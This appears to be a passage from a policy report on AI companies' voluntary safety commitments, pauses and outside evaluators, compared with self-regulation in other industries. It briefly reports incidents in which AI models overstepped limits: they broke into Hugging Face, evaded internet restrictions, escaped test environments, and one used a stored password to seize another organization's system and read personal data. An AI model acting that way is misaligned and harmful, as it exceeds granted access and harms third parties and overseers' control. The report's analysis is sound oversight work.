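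The signatories also promised to be open about their models' abilities and risks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its safety documents. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The commitments set no penalty and name no body to settle such a dispute.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, also relies on the companies. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and leaves open later regulation. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". It does not set a level of danger at which a company must stop, so a company could comply fully and still release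 any model it chose. Outsiders can, however, check whether a company has appointed an external auditor.

### Studies that score the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier set of promises, which 16 companies made to the Biden administration from July 2023 onward. The researchers built a detailed rubric from the eight commitments and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

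A zero here means a company disclosed nothing relevant, but it could still have good security. Companies have a reason not to describe their defenses to hackers. OpenAI's 83% has a similar limitation, since a company can earn points by publishing documents that require little of it. The study is better evidence of how much outsiders can verify than of how safely the companies behave.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company could have reached 52% just by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. Almost no company specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

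Neither study tests whether a company stops when stopping is expensive. Such cases are rare, and before 2026 there were too few to score.

### What the companies held back in 2026

The companies showed more restraint in the second half of 2026 than in any earlier period, but they also kept releasing models.

| Date in 2026 | Restraint | Release |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds its largest planned run until the 28th; Anthropic reveals a pause of several weeks | |
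| 3 September | | OpenAI starts to release GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses other training and tool use by its most capable models | |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 30 September | | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon, at first with restricted access |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
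| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay and a 14-day wait | |

Most of the early pauses followed accidents. OpenAI paused training in August after its models broke into Hugging Face, and again in September after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's pause followed two incidents of its own. Anthropic's stock market filing later described four models that escaped their test environments and reached outside systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, in one case a model used a stored password to take control of another organization's system and read somebody's personal data.

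We can learn fairly little about a company's character from a pause after a public accident, because a careless company facing angry customers and officials would probably pause too. These pauses did slow the companies down, but they are better evidence that companies respond to embarrassment than that they act before anything goes wrong.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative. The company had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what its users had authorized, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. The decision cost OpenAI sales, and Google announced a rival model two days after the report. But customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company interested only in money might have made the same choice.

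Other delays in 2026, including the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were not the companies' decision and so do not count as self-restraint. Fortune (2026) reports that officials also forced OpenAI to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

### Anthropic's six weeks and 14 days

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei attributes this to a higher standard of safety and says no incident prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News, and the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied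 in January.

According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. But the research organization METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

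Anthropic's share price closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but this is poor evidence about the cost of the delay because investors already knew of it from the October filing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that index funds had to buy the shares that day.

According to the same critique, people outside Anthropic have no direct way to know that the delay happened, because they did not see the original schedule and will not see training begin. The author still believes that something was moved, because a false statement in a stock market filing carries legal risk. That risk is a real but limited check on the company, since it applies to whether there was a delay but not to how long Anthropic would have needed anyway to prepare its computers and staff.

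The 14-day wait before Anthropic can use a new model to improve later ones is harder to verify. It applies only to models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic may still use them for safety and security work during the wait if it judges them safe enough. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches notes that the company hasn't promised to publish a log. The wait is also a small handicap. If the length of the tasks Anthropic's best model can handle doubles every four months, a 14-day delay leaves researchers with a model that handles tasks about 92% as long as the new one can.

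Anthropic has also paused the general release of some new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei says such setbacks have led to "costly delays". Earlier, from February to June 2026, the company held back Mythos, and Amodei estimated that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That four-month delay is the longest voluntary one among these cases, and for part of it the public knew that the model existed and was not on general sale.

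*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by Zvi, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but will slow the frontier in other ways only if the rest of the industry does too. Zvi also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own AI research. The training delay and the 14-day wait go slightly further than his reading suggests, but neither commits the company to staying behind a rival.

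The table grades the main promises and actions by how much they reveal about a company's willingness to limit itself:

| | Cost to the company | What outsiders can see | How easily the company can change it | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–2026 | About a week's delay in the best-known case | The text, and results the company chose to publish | Openly, at any time | Low |
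| OpenAI's framework | A pause in work on Astra | The text and some test results | Openly, including in response to a rival | Low to moderate |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Little that is visible | The text and some test results, sometimes late | Openly, at any time | Low |
| Seoul commitments | Little so far | Whether a framework exists | Each company sets its own danger point | Low |
| White House Accord | Little so far | Whether a company appoints an auditor | Voluntary | Low |
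| Holding back Mythos | Probably months of a lead | Absence from general sale | Ended when the company chose | Moderate to high |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales | Absence from the market | The company can release it later | Moderate |
| Six-week training delay | Up to half of a short lead | Company statements, one with legal liability | Ends when the company is satisfied | Moderate |
| 14-day wait | Small | Almost nothing | A trial that the company can end | Low |

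AI companies have sometimes given up time and money for safety, but the written commitments that were supposed to make them do so have become more conditional. An outsider can therefore have some confidence that a company will be careful next month, but cannot predict what it will do under heavier pressure.

### Whether good practice spreads

Amodei defends voluntary action by arguing that other companies copy it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In his account, Anthropic shows that a safety practice is possible, and rivals adopt it because they want the same recruits, customers and good press. In his November essay, Amodei says he asks new employees who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

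There is some evidence that when one AI company sets itself limits, other companies and governments adopt similar ones. OpenAI published its safety framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed five months later. Some companies adopted similar filters against requests for help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union then began to require companies to publish frameworks. When Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators in September 2026, OpenAI promised to match it, though thezvi finds that neither has given evaluators fully employee-like access.

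Anthropic was probably not the only reason these policies spread. The British government was also pressing companies for them in 2023, before it hosted the first AI safety summit, and the Seoul commitments later set a deadline. The practices that spread furthest, such as publishing a framework or adding a filter, were also fairly easy to adopt without falling behind competitors. The promise to stop did not spread in a form that held up against competition, and Anthropic itself gave it up.

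Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic thereby draws its rivals into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. If the best practices are still inadequate, the race toward superintelligence could do more harm than the safety race does good. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race.

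On 30 November, OpenAI declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier company to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the declaration contains no threshold, timeline or enforcement body. Rivals could adopt it without changing their plans.

Amodei himself wrote in the November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," as quoted by Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. He argued that one careless company can endanger the public, however careful the others are. As a hypothetical illustration, if five companies each independently had a 90% chance of keeping a safety promise in a given year, the chance that all five kept it would be 59%. OpenAI had similarly said in June that democratic governments, not private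 companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

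## What other industries show about self-regulation and paid auditors

Even if AI companies should not be the only ones policing themselves, a law could leave some of the policing to them or to assessors they pay. Chemical manufacturers, banks, nuclear operators and Boeing have all policed themselves, with very different results.

### A safety code without penalties

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1989 with the Responsible Care program. Members had to adopt six codes on matters such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies, but the association relied mainly on members' own progress reports. It had not expelled any member for breaking the codes when Andrew King and Michael Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

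King and Lenox followed about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996, some owned by members of the program and some not. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size and industry. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than the others to begin with, and they then improved more slowly.

The companies reported their own emissions. They also chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that King and Lenox could not measure. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for that choice in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16%.

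In a companion study of accidents, though, they found that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by roughly two-thirds. An explosion is expensive for the company that causes it and embarrassing for the whole industry, while few people can trace slightly higher routine emissions to one plant. If AI companies respond to the same incentives, a voluntary code might reduce the number of break-ins that become public and do little about risks that nobody outside the company can see.

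### Banks that measure their own risk

Since 2007, European regulators have let many large banks use their own models to work out how much capital they need. Capital is the money from shareholders that absorbs losses. Under the international rules of the time, a bank multiplied each loan by a risk weight and needed capital of at least 8% of the total.

On standard assumptions, if a bank estimates that a company has a 1% chance of defaulting within a year, the risk weight is about 92%, and the bank must hold 7.4 million euros of capital against a loan of 100 million euros. If the bank makes a more optimistic estimate of 0.5%, the weight falls to about 70% and the required capital falls to 5.6 million euros, which is 1.8 million less.

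*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, used German loan records to test whether banks did this. Banks had switched to the new system one group of loans at a time, so the same bank had some loans whose capital depended on its own estimates and others that still carried fixed weights.

In the working-paper version, default rates in the first group were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had predicted. The banks charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. Banks that stood to gain more from low estimates understated the risk by more, and large banks gained at the expense of small ones.

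The financial crisis began soon after the switch, so some of the unexpected defaults may have been bad luck. But the crisis also hit the loans with fixed weights, and the banks had not underestimated defaults on those loans in the same way.

Banks needed official approval before using their models, but this was not enough, because a complicated model involves many choices that a bank can defend one at a time. A company estimating the catastrophic risk of its own AI would have even more freedom, because there is no record like the banks' past defaults to check its estimate against.

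Bank regulators later set a crude limit on how much a bank's own models could lower its risk-weighted assets. Under a 2017 agreement, that total may not fall below 72.5% of the figure that standard weights would give. Lawmakers could similarly let a company argue that its AI model is safe, but only below a compute ceiling that applies however low the company estimates the risk to be.

### Nuclear operators as each other's hostages

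The most encouraging case is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electricity companies set up in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees studied it for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), using interviews and internal documents. The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close every plant.

INPO sends teams of experienced operators to examine each plant every couple of years. It rates the plant and gives the results to the company's chief executive, and the industry's executives hear about the ratings at an annual meeting. A poor rating can also raise the company's insurance premiums. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to one or two per reactor a year in the early 1990s.

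The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the government. INPO criticized the plant's management privately for years without much effect. In March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

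Rees had no comparison group, because every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. INPO keeps its ratings confidential, which encourages frankness but prevents the public from checking them. The system also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

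### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve parts of their own company's designs on the agency's behalf. At Boeing, the FAA once appointed these employees, and they reported to the agency. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to Boeing managers.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. In September 2020, the House transportation committee's final report found that Boeing had withheld important information about this software from the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees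 who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the agency.

The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who answered said they perceived undue pressure. In 2021, the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not make the representatives independent enough. Roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees, more than 30 each.

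The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report with hindsight about which warnings mattered. Flying became much safer during the decades in which the FAA delegated this work, so the case doesn't show that delegation must fail. But Congress thought the representatives' link to Boeing's managers was dangerous. In December 2020 it gave the FAA the power to approve each representative and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

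After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped Boeing's production of the aircraft at 38 a month. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. Boeing could request an increase, but the FAA decided whether to allow it.

### Why the nuclear institute did better

| | Exposure to another firm's accident | Regulator behind the scheme | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical code | Moderate | Little role in enforcing the code | Almost none |
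| Banks' risk models | High in a crisis, low in normal years | Approved the models but struggled to check them | Weak, because understatement was hard to prove |
| INPO | Very high | Could close a plant | Shutdowns, insurance premiums, pressure from other executives |
| Boeing | Limited, since Boeing's accidents hurt Boeing most | Present, but short of staff | Severe, but mostly after the crashes |

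A company may be careless even when an accident would hurt it badly. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, yet managers facing a deadline had underestimated a danger that might never have led to an accident. At INPO, executives from other nuclear companies, who did not share a careless operator's deadlines, had their own reasons to press it to improve. The operator also knew that the government might shut it down if it ignored them.

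Federal law makes nuclear operators financially responsible for each other's accidents. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator may have to contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor it owns. An owner of ten reactors could owe about $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

Something similar happens informally in AI. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Congress responded with bills that would restrict OpenAI's competitors too. Lawmakers could strengthen this effect by making each large AI company liable for up to, say, $5 billion if another company's model caused a disaster and that company could not pay for the damage.

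An important weakness of the comparison with INPO is that AI companies have less reason to help each other than nuclear operators did, and more reason to hide problems. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had regional monopolies, so an operator could show a neighbor how to run a safer plant without losing customers. An AI company that reveals its methods may help a rival overtake it, and may gain customers when a rival has an accident. A body like INPO would therefore need a stronger regulator in AI than it has had in nuclear power.

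### An experiment with auditors' pay

An outside auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client, so hiring one may not solve the problem of companies judging themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to pay a private auditor to measure their pollution every year. Each factory chose its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's regulator and 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They left about half under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

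1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common pool, so the money did not come from the factory being audited.
3. They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements, which is known as back-checking.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when about 59% did. Many of their readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems kept filing false reports for the factories that hired them directly. The problem was therefore how factories hired and paid auditors, and replacing a few dishonest ones would not have solved it.

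The factories' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would make an average factory cleaner than about 58% of factories. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most heavily.

This is the best evidence from these industries because factories were randomly assigned to the new system. But the researchers changed several things at once and cannot say how much each contributed. They also had a physical quantity to measure. Honest engineers using the same instrument should get similar readings from a chimney, but experts can honestly disagree about whether an AI system is dangerous.

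For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled the number of inspections at some Gujarat factories, choosing the extra visits at random. This had little effect on pollution. They calculated that inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because officials had a good idea of which factories polluted most. A regulator for AI should likewise be free to decide which company to investigate, even if auditors for routine audits are chosen by lottery.

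A company's power to dismiss its auditor can matter more than the fee it pays. Suppose an AI evaluator earns $10 million a year from a company and hopes to keep the contract for five years. If a damaging report would raise its chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, reporting honestly would cost it $20 million on average. A regulator that rechecked one report in five, and caught every false report it rechecked, would have to threaten a penalty of more than $100 million to make lying unprofitable. If the company could not dismiss the evaluator, a small penalty would be enough.

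### A FINRA for AI

In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body for AI like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

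FINRA is a private organization that brokers fund and, in most cases, must join. It writes rules for member firms, sends its own examiners to inspect them, and can fine or expel them. Brokers therefore pay for their examiners but cannot choose or dismiss them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, approves its rule changes and can overturn its penalties.

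Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because it is backed by the SEC and nearly a century of securities law. In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably cannot legally expel a broker before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. The advocacy group Better Markets doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's support, and expects an AI equivalent with no government agency overseeing it to be even weaker.

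An AI version of FINRA could therefore do the same job only if Congress first gave it most of the legal backing that FINRA has. Without that backing, it would have little more power over its members than the chemical industry's association had.

Because there are so few frontier companies, a self-regulatory body for AI would also depend heavily on its largest member. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can offend any one of them without much risk. If five AI companies funded a similar body in proportion to their revenue, the largest might provide 40% of its budget. Compulsory membership would stop that company from leaving, but it could still demand lenient rules, so a majority of the board should come from outside the industry.

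### California's two bills on assessors

California's Senate Bill 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, would let several private organizations compete to certify AI models. In the version McNerney introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general would approve these organizations and could withdraw the approval. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer could use its certificate as a defense if sued over harm its model caused.

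The defense would give companies a reason to volunteer, but it would also make it more dangerous to let them choose their certifier. Suppose three organizations are equally competent, but the strictest rejects half of all models and the most lenient rejects a tenth. A company that wants legal protection will go to the most lenient, and the other two will lose business until they relax their standards. The attorney general could prevent this only by noticing that one organization's standards had slipped, which requires the expertise that the state hoped to get from the private sector.

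The 2025 text of Assembly Bill 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency, let people report auditors' misconduct, and restrict conflicts of interest. Auditors with bad records would be easier to identify. But companies would still choose and pay their auditors, as they will under Illinois's audit law, and the bill has no equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks.

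Ramzanali and Lenhart reported in December 2026 that California will soon start designating and overseeing independent organizations that verify AI risks. The effect will depend on whether the state ever repeats an organization's tests, because approving assessors does little to change their incentives.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. To carry this out, it first announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work.

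The American Conservative claimed that Anthropic was paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. But Anthropic's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), says that the two companies "each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity in this area" over that period. Their planned spending therefore totals at least $2 billion, and the announcement doesn't describe Anthropic's share as a fee.

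But Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly for now, although it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Press accounts of the announcement give no figure for the payment. The magazine was therefore wrong to present the $1 billion as a price, though it was right that Accenture depends on Anthropic for money.

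Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. Under a December 2025 deal, the two set up a joint business group to sell AI services to large firms, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Anthropic's models. A harsh safety report could hurt Accenture's sales. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation work, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. They wrote that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the companies, a standard Accenture does not appear to meet.

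The case for choosing Accenture is that few organizations have enough staff to do this work, and a consulting firm with many clients depends less on any one of them than a small specialist would. The arrangement is also not exclusive, as The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes. Accenture can work for other developers, and Anthropic can add other evaluators.

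It has since added METR, a nonprofit funded by donors. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

Critics also question METR's independence. The American Conservative alleges that part of METR's money comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR says it accepts nothing from AI companies or their executives. A donor with ties to Anthropic has less influence than a client who can cancel a contract, but a publicly run pool would remove both concerns.

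### How much the evaluators can see and publish

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Not seeing the architecture could make it harder for them to tell whether a new design has made a limit on compute looser.

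Anthropic has three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Same as level 2 |

METR is at the third level, while SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is at the first. Evaluators at the upper two levels can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it hides. Reuters reported that in the negotiation that preceded these terms, Anthropic and OpenAI had each sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

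An assessment METR had begun earlier gives some idea of how this might work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying the assessment was separate from the embedded program. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

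METR published two important findings that contradicted Anthropic, which an assessor who only wanted to please the company would be unlikely to do. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

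But outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. McCandlish defended the removal by arguing that the details would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was studying. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but it doesn't explain why nobody else should see it in private.

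A committee of the British House of Commons put that question to Anthropic in November, when it asked for the unredacted report. In a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy within a week. In effect, he wanted a chance to back-check the evaluators. A government laboratory with secure premises and its own technical staff would be better equipped to do this than a parliamentary committee.

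### Who controls the assessor and the limit

The table compares these arrangements with the one in Gujarat. The entries for the two California bills follow their 2025 texts.

| | Picks the assessor | Pays | Can dismiss | Checks the assessor | Can change the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | A lottery | A common pool | The researchers | A second team of engineers | The government |
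| FINRA | FINRA | Brokers, through compulsory fees | FINRA | The SEC | FINRA with the SEC's approval, or Congress |
| SB 813 | The company, from an approved list | The company | The company, by switching, or the state | The attorney general | The certifying organization, under state oversight |
| AB 1405 | The company | The company | The company | A state register that takes complaints | Not covered |
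| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No outside body | Anthropic |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors | Anthropic, by ending its access | Readers, as far as redactions allow | Anthropic |

A common pool would be easy to fund. Going by their recent results, OpenAI and Anthropic together have nearly $120 billion in annual revenue, so a 0.1% levy would raise about $120 million a year. A public body could use that money to pay evaluators and decide where each one works.

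Assigning auditors to AI companies at random would be harder. Gujarat had plenty of auditors for a fairly routine job, but few people can assess a frontier model, and a new team may need months to learn a company's systems. If only four teams in the world were qualified, a company would soon know all of them. A regulator could still rotate the teams every two or three years and exclude any that sold other services to the company.

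Back-checks are more practical. A second team could repeat some of the tests, recount the operations in a training run or reread the evidence behind a few conclusions. If an evaluator made 30 factual claims, three of them false, and the second team rechecked six at random, the team would have about a 50% chance of picking at least one false claim. Rechecking 12 would raise the chance to 80%. A judgement such as "the risk is low" would be harder to recheck, though the second team could at least record whether it agreed.

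Even an honest evaluator could not keep a limit in place if the company could change it. Anthropic, for instance, can revise the early warning threshold that METR thinks its models may have crossed. A law could let private assessors do the measuring but allow only Congress or a public agency to change the limit, as the FAA let Boeing's employees approve parts of an aircraft but set the production cap itself.
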